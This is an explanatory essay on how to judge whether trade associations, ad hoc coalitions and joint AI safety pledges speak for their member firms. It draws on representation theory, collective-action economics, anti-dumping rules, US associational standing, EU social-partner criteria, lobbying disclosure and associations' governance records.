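# Do Industry Coalitions Speak for Their Members? How to Judge Trade Associations and Joint AI Safety Pledges

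## What it means for an industry coalition to speak for its members

An industry coalition is any arrangement through which competing firms speak or make promises together, from a permanent trade association with its own staff to a single signed pledge. Larrain and Prufer trace such coalitions back at least a thousand years, and group medieval guilds with chambers of commerce and standard-setting organisations. Governments often deal with coalitions because officials can seldom ask every firm in turn what it thinks, or ask each one to change its conduct without a new law. A recent example is the AI safety accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). How much weight a joint statement deserves depends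 on what kind of coalition makes it and exactly what it claims.

### The kinds of coalition

The most familiar kind of industry coalition is the trade association, a membership organisation of firms in one industry that is funded mainly by dues and represents its members to government and the public. The Financial Services Roundtable, for years among the most prominent in American finance, expelled nearly half its members in December 2017. According to *Who Governs the Business Association?* (Egerod, Libgober and Thieme, 2026), the board, on about two months' notice, approved a bylaw that restricted membership to banks with at least $25 billion in assets and the payment networks Visa and Mastercard. Thirty-seven firms had to leave, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was in line to become the Roundtable's next chairman. The remaining members soon merged the Roundtable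 with another banking association to form the Bank Policy Institute.

A cross-industry association takes in firms from many sectors. Austria's Business Chamber, the Wirtschaftskammer, is unusual because the law compels firms to join it. Its members also have equal voting rights, according to Streeck and Hassel's *Interest group organization* (2002). By contrast, firms form an ad hoc coalition around one issue and then let it lapse. AI companies came together in this way in August 2026 for an open letter about the threat of cyberattacks. The campaign group Public Citizen called the letter hypocritical, saying the same industry had blocked regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

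Some coalitions write rules. Standards bodies agree on technical specifications. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute, whose members include equipment makers and network operators, does this for mobile networks. Streeck and Hassel explain that governments have largely left telecoms standards to producers because the technical detail is often more than public authorities can handle. A self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds, sets rules for its members and can also penalise them, often under a government agency's supervision. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine or expel brokerage firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

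A joint pledge is a public promise that several firms make together about their own conduct. No law obliges them to keep it, and they need no organisation to make it. For example, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists commitments by AI companies, including one to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous flaws. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

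The last kind of coalition conceals whom it speaks for. Citizens for Fire Safety described itself as "a coalition of fire professionals, educators, community activists" and others. The Center for Public Integrity's *American Chemistry Council lied about lobbying role on flame retardants, consultant says* reports that three makers of flame retardants, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL, formed it in June 2007, while a California bill against some of these chemicals was moving through the state senate. Executives of the three companies made up its board. The companies gave it about $17 million between 2008 and 2010, according to federal tax records cited in JOIFF's *Incident Report*. After a newspaper exposed the arrangement, the group changed its website to call itself a trade association. The Los Angeles Times' *Exposed* (2015) reported that its former head, Grant Gillham, said the industry's campaign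 killed 58 of 60 such bills around the country in five years.

A front group like this one is an extreme case, but hidden funding is common in politics. "Dark money" groups spend on elections without disclosing where their money comes from. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to such groups and to super PACs (committees that spend heavily on elections) ahead of the 2026 midterms. Outsiders who don't know who funds a group cannot compare what it says with what its backers want.

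### A report and a promise

Coalitions make two kinds of claims, which people who deal with them often confuse. They report what their industry wants, and they promise what their members will do. A report is right or wrong when the coalition makes it, and we can check it by finding out what the firms think. A promise can be sincere when it is made and still be broken a year later, so we have to check it against what the members do. Reports also often cover a whole industry, including non-members, while a promise without legal force can cover only the firms that made it.

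A coalition can be believable when it reports its members' views but nearly useless for making promises on their behalf, as employers in the European Union show. Since 1992, agreements between the European associations of business and labour have been able to become EU legislation. Yet national employers' groups, as Streeck and Hassel described them in 2002, had little wish to let a European body make binding decisions for them. A weak body suited them better because it could not commit them to anything. An official could reasonably believe that body when it said that employers disliked a proposal, but would have been wrong to expect it to deliver a compromise.

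When a coalition has real power over its members, its promises about their conduct can be credible without being evidence of their opinions. Suppose a self-regulatory organisation assures a ministry that brokers will keep a new class of records. If it can fine those who don't, the ministry has some reason to believe the assurance, even if most brokers think the rule is a waste of time. Governments sometimes supply this power themselves. Streeck and Hassel note that a state may extend an association's agreement to every firm in the group, including non-members, in which case the promise is credible because the law backs it.

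### Resembling the members and acting for them

Political theorists have studied what it means to speak for others far more thoroughly than writers on business have. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. For Pitkin, to represent is to "make present again" those who are absent. She separated several senses of the word, two of which matter most for coalitions. A descriptive representative resembles those it represents by sharing their interests, experience or circumstances. A substantive representative acts for them and is judged by whether its actions serve their interests.

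Resembling the members does not guarantee serving their interests, nor the reverse. A board might have the same mix of small, medium and large firms as the industry and still lobby for a licensing rule that only the large ones can afford. A board of five very large firms might win a tax exemption that helps small firms most. An association can also come to resemble its members more closely by expelling the members it does not resemble, as in the Roundtable's purge. Egerod and colleagues observe that such a purge could even make a group more democratic internally, though it now represents a narrower and richer part of finance.

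Pitkin also described a formal side to representation. Authorisation is how a representative gets its position, and accountability is how the represented can punish it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither sets a standard for how well a representative behaves. An association's board may win a clean election and still misjudge what members think about a particular bill, so reading the bylaws is not enough to establish whether the board reflects members' views.

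Some later theorists hold that a person or body becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts it as one. On this view, a minister who invites one association to talks but not its rival helps to create the industry's spokesman. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* objects that Pitkin's phrase "standing for" obscures the fact that a portrait always shows its subject as something. A trade association that says small banks fear a rule is portraying them as fearful, and that portrayal may be inaccurate even if the association has every right to act for them.

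This literature mostly leaves aside promises made on behalf of the represented. For Pitkin, a representative is accountable to the represented, who can vote it out. A coalition that promises good conduct needs power in the other direction, over the firms it represents.

### Why firms free-ride and the largest often pay

A coalition also cannot take its members' support for granted. The economist Mancur Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) summarizes why, using an argument he began developing in the 1960s. If farmers win a tariff by lobbying, the price rises for every grower of the crop, including those who paid nothing towards the campaign. One farmer's dues will almost never decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money and hopes that others pay, which economists call free-riding. When everyone reasons this way, a large group may get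 nothing it wants, however strongly its members agree.

Small groups overcome the free-rider problem more easily, and so do groups in which one member has a great deal at stake. A firm will pay for a whole lobbying campaign by itself if its own share of the industry's gain is worth more than the campaign costs. Suppose a tax change is worth $100 million to an industry and the campaign for it costs $5 million. A firm with a tenth of the gain gets $10 million, so it has good reason to pay alone. Twenty smaller firms with 4.5 per cent each would get only $4.5 million apiece, so none of them would pay alone, but they still collect $90 million between them if the large firm does. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

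The industry still ends up with less lobbying than would be best for it. The large firm gets only a tenth of the return, so it stops spending once another dollar brings the industry less than ten dollars. The smaller firms have even less reason to keep spending.

A firm that helps fund an association can threaten to stop paying. Egerod and colleagues find that many American associations charge tiered dues that leave them dependent on a few large members, and that large firms are over-represented on their boards. Olson's "exploitation" may therefore be a fair trade from the large firm's point of view, because it gets a good deal of say over the message in return for carrying the cost.

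Olson argues that large groups survive by offering selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. For example, farm organisations have collected dues out of the rebates that farm cooperatives pay, and professional bodies offer journals, certification and insurance. The number of members is therefore weak evidence of agreement with a group's lobbying, since a firm may have joined for the insurance.

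The same reasoning applies to promises. Olson observed that when firms restrict output to raise a price, a firm that doesn't restrict its own output still gets the higher price. In a joint safety pledge, the shared benefit is public trust or the absence of a strict law, and a signatory that skips the demanding part of the pledge still benefits. Signing takes little effort, and without a penalty or a private reason to comply, each firm does best by breaking the promise while the others keep it.

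### Two sets of demands

Even an association with secure funds has to please government officials as well as its members. Schmitter and Streeck (1981), in *The Organization of Business Interests*, called business associations "Janus-like", after the Roman god with two faces. An association must offer its members enough to keep their dues coming, which they named the logic of membership, and offer officials enough to win access and concessions, which they named the logic of influence. They started from the hypothesis that an association's structure is usually a compromise between the two.

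The compromise is uncomfortable because the two logics favour different organisations. Members prefer a small group of similar firms whose position is close to their own, and some of the Roundtable's members had complained that admitting more diverse firms made it lose focus. Officials get more use from a broad association that can moderate its members' demands and strike a bargain. Schmitter and Streeck also distinguished between representing members, where an association puts pressure on the government, and controlling them, where it offers the government their compliance in return for privileges. This is close to the difference between a report and a promise, and they treat the two as separate activities that an association can combine in different proportions.

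Officials have practical reasons to prefer dealing with a single association. A broad association settles many disputes between firms beforehand, so the ministry has one negotiation instead of thirty. Streeck and Hassel add that associations bring expert knowledge, lend legitimacy to contested decisions and help to carry them out, since a voluntary body often has more influence over its members than a public agency does. But businesses rarely unite in one association. A 1980s study that Streeck and Hassel cite, covering 56 sectors in nine countries, found more than 16 business associations for every trade union. Governments have therefore given favoured associations the exclusive right to represent their sector, and a few have made membership compulsory.

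All of those advantages depend on an accurate report. If the association misstates what its members want, the official bases a rule on bad information and makes concessions in return for consent that the firms never gave. The firms may then resist or ignore the rule, and the association's help in carrying it out is wasted. A monopoly makes the error harder to notice. Members who dislike what an ordinary association says can resign, and outsiders can notice a run of resignations, but firms cannot resign from a compulsory chamber. Officials can compare the association's account with what large companies tell them directly, but small companies often cannot lobby on their own.

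A coalition's word therefore needs checking from several sides. Coverage and authorisation bear on reports and promises alike, match tests the report, and delivery and enforcement test the promise:

1. Coverage: what share of the industry, counted by firms, output or another stated measure, belongs to the coalition or has signed up to it?
2. Authorisation: by what rules and practice do the members give the coalition its position?
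3. Match: how closely does that position agree with what the members want or say on their own?
4. Delivery: how far do the members do what the coalition promised on their behalf?
5. Enforcement: what does a member lose if it breaks the joint promise, and who can impose the loss?

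## How courts and governments decide who may speak for an industry

Some legal rights belong to an industry as a whole, so officials need a rule for deciding whether an organisation represents it. Trade authorities add up the output of the firms supporting a request. American federal judges look for at least one injured member, while the European Commission looks for recognised national organisations that can negotiate. An association could easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

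### Output and the right to request an anti-dumping case

In trade law, a company dumps a product when it exports it for less than its normal value, usually the price in the exporter's home market. A country that finds that dumping injures its domestic producers may put an extra duty on the imports. The investigation normally begins with a written application "by or on behalf of the domestic industry". Article 5.4 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, usually known as the Anti-Dumping Agreement, defines that phrase numerically.

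Before opening a case, the authorities must examine how much support and opposition domestic producers have expressed. The supporters must produce more than 50 per cent of the combined output of the firms that took a side, and at least 25 per cent of the whole domestic industry's output.

Suppose a country's producers make 100 units of steel pipe a year. Firms making 30 units support an application, firms making 25 oppose it, and the rest are silent. The supporters make 54.5 per cent of the output of firms that took a side (30 of 55 units) and 30 per cent of total output, so the application passes. Now suppose firms making 24 units support it, firms making 10 oppose it, and the rest are silent. The supporters' share among firms that took a side rises to 70.6 per cent (24 of 34 units), but the application fails because their 24 per cent of total output is below the 25 per cent floor.

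Article 5.4's majority test counts only the output of firms that take a side, so supporters pass it whenever they produce more than opponents. They must also account for at least a quarter of the industry's output. Firms making 25% of the output could therefore start a case over the objections of firms making 24%, while the firms making the other 51% said nothing.

A silent firm is left out of the comparison between supporters and opponents, but its output still counts in the industry total, which makes the 25 per cent floor harder for supporters to reach. A firm that dislikes an application therefore does better to oppose it openly, because silence helps block the case only if supporters fall short of that floor. Silence is also poor evidence of what a firm wants, since a firm that favours a duty may stay silent and let its rivals pay the lawyers.

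The result can depend on which firms count as the domestic industry. Article 4.1 lets the authorities leave out producers that import the dumped product themselves, or that have corporate ties to its exporters or importers. Suppose supporters make 22 of the 100 units, and an opponent that also imports pipe makes 20. Support is 22 per cent if that opponent is included, and the application fails. If the authorities leave it out, support rises to 22 of 80 units, or 27.5 per cent, and its opposition no longer counts. The exclusion is reasonable because a firm that profits from cheap imports has different interests from one that competes with them, but it gives officials some influence over the result.

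Applicants must supply much of the evidence for the calculation. When they apply on the industry's behalf, they must list all known domestic producers, or associations of them, and describe those producers' output as far as possible. The authorities then check the evidence, and may estimate support and opposition from a statistically valid sample if the industry has an exceptionally large number of producers. The WTO text also recognises that in some countries workers or their representatives may apply or support an application.

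Under the same treaty, an association's right to take part in an open case depends on how many of its members are domestic producers, not on how much they produce. Under Article 6.11, a domestic association is an interested party, with rights to submit evidence and see the other side's, if most of its members make the product in that country. An association of six small manufacturers and five large importers would qualify, even if the importers paid most of its bills.

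Article 5.4 requires applicants to show their support as a share of the whole industry, which few trade associations do when they write to a minister. It does not cover how an association reached its position or how strongly a firm supports the application it has signed. Applicants who pass the test can still lose the case, because the authorities also need evidence of dumping and injury. In special circumstances, the authorities may open an investigation without an application from the industry.

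### Suing on members' behalf in the United States

American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. A trade association often has no such injury of its own, because a new rule falls on its members, such as apple growers or website operators. In *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court set out when an association may sue over its members' injuries instead.

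The dispute began with a North Carolina rule that closed containers of apples could show no grade except the federal one. The rule became a statute in 1973. Washington State had its own grades, equal to or stricter than the federal ones, and its growers spent about $1 million a year complying with the inspections those grades required. They shipped about 40 million closed containers a year, and nearly 500,000 ended up in North Carolina. Growers bought boxes with the grades already printed, before they knew where the apples would go. Some paid 5 to 15 cents a carton to blot out the grade, and others lost customers.

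An association can sue for its members under *Hunt* if it meets three conditions:

- Its members would have standing to sue in their own right.
- The interests it seeks to protect are relevant to its purpose.
- Neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part in the lawsuit.

North Carolina objected that the Washington commission was a state agency with no members whose claims it could bring. But growers and dealers elected its 13 commissioners from among themselves. They also paid for all its work, including the lawsuit, through levies of about $1.75 million a year, which could rise only if a majority of growers voted for it. From this, Chief Justice Warren Burger concluded that the growers and dealers had "all of the indicia of membership". The levies were compulsory, but he thought this was no more of a problem than compulsory membership of a bar association. The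 commission went on to win the case.

Control and funding could therefore substitute for formal membership, and a court has since used the same reasoning to turn organisations away. Dickinson Wright's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Proposed Expansion Of Associational Standing* (2026) describes a suit by two environmental groups that had no members in the ordinary sense and asked the court to treat their board members, supporters and staff as members. The judges refused. Staff influence an organisation because they carry out its work, and neither group claimed that it existed to serve its employees. The court looked for people whose interests the organisation exists to advance, who benefit most from its work and who have enough influence to ensure that it represents their views.

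The *Hunt* conditions do not require an association to represent a minimum share of its industry, so one with 2 per cent can sue as easily as one with 90 per cent. It also does not have to show that most of its members support the lawsuit. An association can seek relief for its whole membership based on one member's injury, as Justice Clarence Thomas complained in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). His example was the American Association of Retired Persons, which could sue over an injury to one of its almost 38 million members.

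Justice Thomas agreed with the rest of the Court that doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had no standing to challenge looser rules on the drug mifepristone. He wrote separately to question whether associations should be able to sue for their members at all. He argued mainly on constitutional grounds that courts traditionally decided only the rights of the parties before them, and that an association with no injury of its own has nothing for a court to remedy. He also pointed out that the members of one plaintiff, the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, were other associations, so the doctors were two steps away from the body claiming to sue for them.

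Thomas's other objections are more relevant to whether an association speaks for its members. An injured firm might want damages while its association wants an injunction, or want to settle when the association wants to continue. If the association loses, the result may not bind its members, so they might be able to bring the same claim again in their own names. In a 1986 case about a trade union, the Supreme Court defended the doctrine mainly on the practical grounds that associations have money and expertise, and that people often join them to pursue shared interests. Thomas replied that convenience cannot override the Constitution. Whoever is right, his example of the firm that wants to settle shows why standing is weak evidence that an association's position matches its members' views. Under *Hunt*, courts compare the lawsuit with the association's purpose, and members who share that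 purpose can still disagree about the lawsuit.

The Court had not acted on these doubts a year later, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Associations Matter More Than Ever for Securing Nationwide Relief*. Its next relevant ruling, *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), concerned the injury a member must show. The Trust relied on a declaration from one member, who lived in Washington and disliked the design of the planned White House ballroom. The majority held in August that the Trust probably lacked standing because distaste is not a concrete injury, and it let construction continue during the litigation.

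A trade association can lose a case by failing to name its members. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out a challenge by the American Chemistry Council and three state chemistry associations to a federal asbestos ban. Their opening brief had dealt with standing in a couple of lines. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that this left the court "guessing" who the members were and how the ban injured them. The court also dismissed petitions from a union and from health groups that wanted stricter rules.

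Technology companies' associations have done better in the same court. In an earlier case, the Fifth Circuit held that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, met all three conditions. In July 2026, another panel ruled on a Texas law requiring social media companies to filter what minors see. Judge Dana Douglas (2026), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, upheld an injunction that NetChoice and a second association had won against the filtering requirement. A students' group, a teenager, an advertising agency and a man who posts about bipolar disorder had also challenged the requirement, but they lacked standing because the law regulated the companies and these challengers had not shown that the companies would probably censor them in response. Standing rules therefore favour an association of regulated firms over other people whom a rule may affect.

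NetChoice's standing was challenged again in March 2026, when Louisiana (2026) argued in an appeal brief that the association had produced no specific evidence of injury to any identified member. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) answered in June that NetChoice had shown injury to many members, and that Louisiana's approach would weaken associations' ability to represent their members. The Chamber also warned that companies could face retaliation for challenging the government. If that danger is real, some firms may strongly support their association's actions but stay quiet in public. If associations had to identify injured members, outsiders would learn more about whom they speak for, but firms would lose some of the protection they get from acting through an association.

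### Representative employers in the European Union

The European Union has a stronger reason to test an association, because agreements between European employers and unions can become EU law and then bind firms outside the organisations that signed them. The European Commission set out its criteria in 1993 and adapted them for individual sectors in 1998. An employers' organisation must operate at European level and have the structures to take part effectively. Its national members must be a recognised part of their country's labour relations system, be able to negotiate agreements, and together represent several countries. The criteria include no minimum share of firms, output or workers that an organisation must represent.

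In December 1995 UNICE, the main European employers' confederation, signed a framework agreement on parental leave with CEEP, which represented public enterprises, and the European Trade Union Confederation. The Council, where the EU's national governments meet, turned the agreement into a directive the following June. UEAPME, an association of small and craft businesses, had not taken part in the negotiations. It asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the directive as it applied to small firms, arguing that UEAPME represented more of these firms than UNICE did.

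The court rejected the application in June 1998, in case T-135/96, *UEAPME v Council*. It held that no association has a general right to take part in negotiations, which are for employers and unions to organise among themselves. But it held that the Commission and the Council must check whether the signatories together are sufficiently representative for the content of the agreement. The European Parliament has no vote on such a directive, so in the court's view the law's democratic legitimacy depends on who signed the agreement. An excluded association can challenge the directive if it can show that the signatories together were not representative enough without it.

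UEAPME's count of small firms did not persuade the judges. The agreement dealt with employment, so they gave more weight to firms as employers than to the number of businesses. A self-employed plumber with no staff, for example, has no employees to grant parental leave to. The court also noted that UNICE had small firms among its members and that the agreement allowed special arrangements for small businesses. Under the ruling, the subject of the agreement determines which firms to count. This is a sound principle, but the ruling does not specify what share of those firms an association must represent to be "sufficiently" representative. Within months, UNICE and UEAPME signed a cooperation agreement that gave the smaller association a place in later negotiations.

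The Commission gets its data on representativeness from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Eurofound's researchers first define the sector using official industry codes. They then list the national affiliates of each European association. Because that list leaves out organisations that did not join, they also search each country for organisations that have members in the sector and bargain with unions there, whether or not these belong to a European association.

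For each employers' organisation, Eurofound then tries to measure density, the members' share of the possible total. It calculates one figure for companies and another for their employees. Suppose a retail association has 200 of a country's 2,000 shops as members, and those 200 employ 60,000 of the trade's 100,000 workers. Its density is 10 per cent by companies and 60 per cent by employees. Eurofound also records which firms the association is willing to admit. An association that takes only large chains may have signed up nearly all of them and still leave out most of the sector. Many of the raw figures come from the associations themselves, and some are estimates.

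Density measures membership, so a silent member counts as much as an active one. The Commission's criteria address this only indirectly, through a test of whether the organisations can negotiate. Judging whether members support an association's position also requires looking at its internal rules on votes and mandates.

### What lobbying registers reveal

Lobbying rules usually require disclosure and leave readers to judge whether the lobbyist is representative. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007, requires federal lobbyists to register and report quarterly. Their reports list the amount spent or earned, the issues and bills involved, and the parts of government the lobbyists contacted. Lobbyists do not have to disclose whether the client supported or opposed a bill.

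The 2007 changes were partly aimed at coalitions that hid their backers. A coalition or association must name any organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and actively helps plan, supervise or control that lobbying. It need not report an organisation that its website already lists as a member or contributor, unless that organisation largely runs the lobbying. The National Association of Manufacturers challenged this rule as a violation of free speech, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

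Under the American law, a company that pays $500,000 but stays out of the planning need not appear in the filing, because the disclosure rule requires both money and participation. Individual donors need not appear either. The law also covers only federal lobbying. Citizens for Fire Safety, the flame-retardant makers' front group, campaigned largely in state legislatures, where state rules apply.

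Under a 2021 agreement between the EU institutions, organisations must join the EU Transparency Register to get certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners. A trade association has to list its aims, the EU proposals it is trying to influence, its members, its own affiliations and the range its yearly lobbying costs fall within. Organisations that do not represent commercial interests must also disclose their main sources of funding, but a trade association does not have to break down its income by member. The register can therefore list a company that pays most of the association's budget alongside one that pays a token fee, without showing the difference.

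These filings can expose a front group or give a researcher a starting membership list. But neither system records which members agreed with a particular position or requires an association to state what share of its industry it covers. To calculate that share, a researcher has to find the industry's total size elsewhere.

### How to measure coverage

Coverage should be measured as a share of the firms that the claim or proposed rule concerns. In *Hunt*, Washington grew about 30 per cent of all American apples but nearly half of those that crossed state lines in closed containers. North Carolina's rule applied to closed containers, so the higher figure was more useful in that dispute. The 30 per cent figure would be more useful in a debate about pesticides in orchards.

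The unit of measurement can change the answer even more. In an imaginary industry of 100 firms, four large firms make 60 per cent of the output and employ 40 per cent of the workers, and 96 small firms of equal size account for the rest. The large firms belong to one association, and 72 of the small firms belong to another.

| Association | Share of firms | Share of output | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
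| Four large firms | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| 72 small firms | 72% | 30% | 45% |

Both associations could call themselves the industry's leading voice and cite accurate figures. If they disagreed about an anti-dumping application and everyone else stayed silent, the large firms would win under Article 5.4 by 60 units to 30. Under the reasoning in *UEAPME*, the association of small firms would be slightly more representative on parental leave. Counting firms suits a rule that costs every business about the same, such as a new annual form. Output is a better measure for prices and supply, and employment is better for working conditions. If an association quotes only one of these figures, it helps to work out the others. The choice of unit also matters in AI, where a few companies train the most capable models and thousands build products on top of them.

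Adding up the memberships of several associations can count the same firm twice. Google, Meta and X belong to both NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, so a joint letter from the two represents fewer companies than the combined total of their membership lists. If one association covers 60 per cent of an industry's output, another covers 50 per cent, and firms that belong to both produce 40 per cent, together they cover 70 per cent. Similarly, how broadly a federation of 30 associations represents an industry depends on how many firms belong to those associations and what share of the industry they make up.

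Membership in an association also doesn't prove that a firm supports its position. In the steel pipe example, producers of 30 units supported the application, producers of 25 opposed it and producers of 45 were silent, so true support could be anywhere from 30 to 75 per cent of output. An association that reports 54.5 per cent is assuming that the silent firms divide in the same way as the ones that spoke. One that reports 75 per cent is counting every silent firm as a supporter. It is more honest to report the whole range, which a survey of the silent firms could narrow.

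## How to find out who decides a coalition's position

An association can include most of an industry and still take its positions from a few firms. Companies that sign a joint pledge have each agreed to its text, but a trade association usually speaks through its board or staff, and many members may never have seen what it sends to a minister. Bylaws, dues schedules, board lists and tax filings help show who decided.

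The broadest evidence on American associations comes from a draft study by Egerod and colleagues. They identified 2,532 trade, business and commercial associations from a standard directory and linked 1,695 of them to annual tax filings covering 2010 to 2020. They also asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the governing documents of 328 randomly chosen associations and obtained 112 sets.

### Bylaws

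Bylaws set out who may vote in an association and on what. American associations submit them when they apply for tax exemption, and the documents then stay on file with the IRS, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *An 11 Step Plan to Organize a New Chamber of Commerce*. Nearly all of the documents that Egerod and colleagues obtained, 107 of 112, contained explicit voting rules. The main types were these:

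| Voting rule | Share of associations in the sample |
|---|---|
| Every member has one vote | 46% |
| Full members have one vote each, and other classes of member have none | 22% |
| Every member sits on the board and has one vote there | 9% |
| Votes rise with a member's dues or size | 10% |
| Only board members vote, although the association has other members | 6% |

About three-quarters of these associations therefore give their full members equal votes. The shares may not hold for American associations in general, because the IRS could not find most of the missing documents, and whether a document was missing was related to when the association was founded. The sample is better evidence of how much the rules vary than of how common each rule is.

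Changing the voting rule can reverse a decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sample Bylaws for Starting a Chamber of Commerce* (2017) lets local chambers choose between giving each member one vote and allocating votes by dues, up to ten per member. Suppose a chamber has eight small members whose dues would give them one vote each and one large member whose dues would give it ten. The large member wants the chamber to support a new road levy, and the other eight oppose it. The motion loses eight to one if each member has one vote, but passes ten to eight if votes depend on dues. In the second case, the chamber can accurately announce that its members voted for the levy.

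The Financial Services Roundtable once used a milder version of weighted voting. In 1993, when it was called the Reserve City Bankers, its bylaws gave the 40 largest eligible institutions four representatives each, the next 40 three and the next 45 two. If all 125 had joined and sent all their representatives, the top 40 would have made up 32 per cent of the members and held 43 per cent of the votes. Representatives had to vote in person, so an institution's share of the vote also depended on how many of them attended.

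What members vote on also matters. Under the Chamber's sample bylaws, the board adopts all of the organisation's policies, and members mainly vote for directors. Even that vote may not happen. The chair appoints a nominating committee, with the board's approval, and the committee proposes exactly as many candidates as there are vacancies. Members then have ten days to nominate someone else by petition. If nobody does, the board declares the proposed candidates elected, so a small business could belong to such a chamber for years without receiving a ballot. The incoming chair can also appoint three to six more directors for one-year terms, again with the board's approval, and the board fills any seat that falls vacant.

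The sample bylaws contain some checks. Directors must step down for a year after two consecutive three-year terms, and neither committees nor staff can set policy without the board's approval. But two-thirds of the board can change the bylaws without asking the members, so a reader of the rules should also check who can amend them.

### Dues schedules

A dues schedule shows how much the association would lose if a member left. Egerod and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the 1,013 associations with usable data charged some members more than others. In the median association, the highest rate was 3.8 times the lowest. The average ratio was 37 because a few associations had much higher ratios, including one of about 6,000 to one.

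Associations with budgets 10 per cent larger tended to have a ratio of highest to lowest rates about 2.4 per cent larger. The gap between the two highest rates showed no similar pattern. Rich associations therefore seem to depend more on a group of large payers than on one dominant firm.

How much of an association's money comes from its largest members depends on how many members pay each rate, as well as on the ratio between the rates. Suppose four large firms pay $250,000 each and 100 small firms pay $5,000 each. The large firms provide $1 million of the $1.5 million total, or two-thirds. If the association had 1,000 small members instead, the same four firms would provide only a sixth. A researcher who has the dues schedule therefore also needs the number of members in each tier.

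Large payers sometimes use their position to bargain. In 2018 the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, which represents Wall Street firms, agreed to cap each member's annual dues at about $1.75 million, according to people who spoke to InvestmentNews for *Wall Street banks to get fee cut from top lobbying group* (2018). Its biggest banks had long complained about their bills and had pushed for the cap. Members had paid $43.8 million in the 2017 fiscal year, so a bank paying $1.75 million would have provided about 4 per cent of the total, in an association with hundreds of members. This is good evidence that large members can win better terms, but the dispute was over the cost of membership, and nobody reported that the banks had threatened to leave in order to change a policy position.

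### Board lists

Most associations publish the names of their directors, and a reader can compare the board with the membership. If 20 of an association's 200 members are large firms, and 15 of its 20 directors come from those firms, then a tenth of the members hold three-quarters of the seats. The comparison takes an afternoon if the membership list is public, but many associations keep theirs private.

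Egerod and colleagues made a similar comparison nationwide. Tax filings list the associations' directors but usually not their employers, so they matched the names to BoardEx, a database of directors and senior managers of listed companies. They linked 7,283 people to 3,667 companies. Listed firms with a seat on an association's board had about eight and a half times the total assets of other listed firms in the same industry. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to lobby the federal government in a given year.

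These figures compare firms on boards with other firms in their industry, whether or not those firms belong to an association. Part of the difference could arise because large firms are more likely to join. The matching also left out most directors, because the researchers could link only 4 per cent of the entries in the median association to a listed company. Many of the rest work for private firms, other associations or state chapters. The study is therefore strong evidence that large listed firms get more seats than small listed firms, but it provides little evidence about how family businesses fare.

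A list from a single year can also mislead, because a firm that holds a seat for one term has less control than one that never leaves. Egerod and colleagues measured how long directors and chief executives stayed:

| Years between two filings | At least half the board remained | No director remained | Same chief executive remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| 4 | 47% | 5% | 72% |
| 7 | 10% | 26% | 42% |
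| 10 | 3% | 46% | 27% |

The second and fourth columns include an association if this happened at least once in the period, and the third includes it only if no director ever remained over that interval. In just over half of associations, a majority of the board had always changed within four years, so permanent control by the same directors looks uncommon. However, the table tracks people rather than companies. A bank can keep its seat for decades by sending its new chief executive when the old one retires, so it helps to write the employer beside each name before comparing old lists with new ones.

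An association's chief executive tends to outlast its board, and a long-serving one may have more influence over the association's position than any member does. Egerod and colleagues cite Alyssa Katz, who argued in a 2015 book on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that its long-time president, Tom Donohue, used the organisation to advance his own political views. They are somewhat sceptical of her argument and did not test how often staff take control. A long tenure could equally mean that the members are satisfied.

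### Tax filings

American trade associations with at least $200,000 in yearly receipts or $500,000 in assets generally have to file Form 990, an annual return that the public can read. One part of it covers governance. The IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* explains that the questions about members are there to give a more accurate picture of where authority lies. Four of the answers are especially useful, and the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) define them:

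- Line 1a gives the number of voting directors. The association must also explain whether a smaller executive committee has broad power to act for the board, and who sits on it.
- Line 4 covers significant changes to the bylaws, such as new voting rights or new qualifications for directors.
- Line 7a shows whether anyone other than the board elects or appoints directors.
- Line 7b shows whether any of the board's governance decisions need approval from members or other outsiders.

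Line 7a is useful when the bylaws are missing. If the answer is "No", either the board chooses its own successors or every member sits on it. If the answer is "Yes", the association must describe the rights of each class of members on a separate schedule.

The form is less useful for finding out who decided a particular policy position. Line 7b covers decisions such as dissolving the association or removing directors, so an association could answer "Yes" and still never consult members about a bill. The association also does not have to report policy changes that the board makes by resolution without altering the bylaws.

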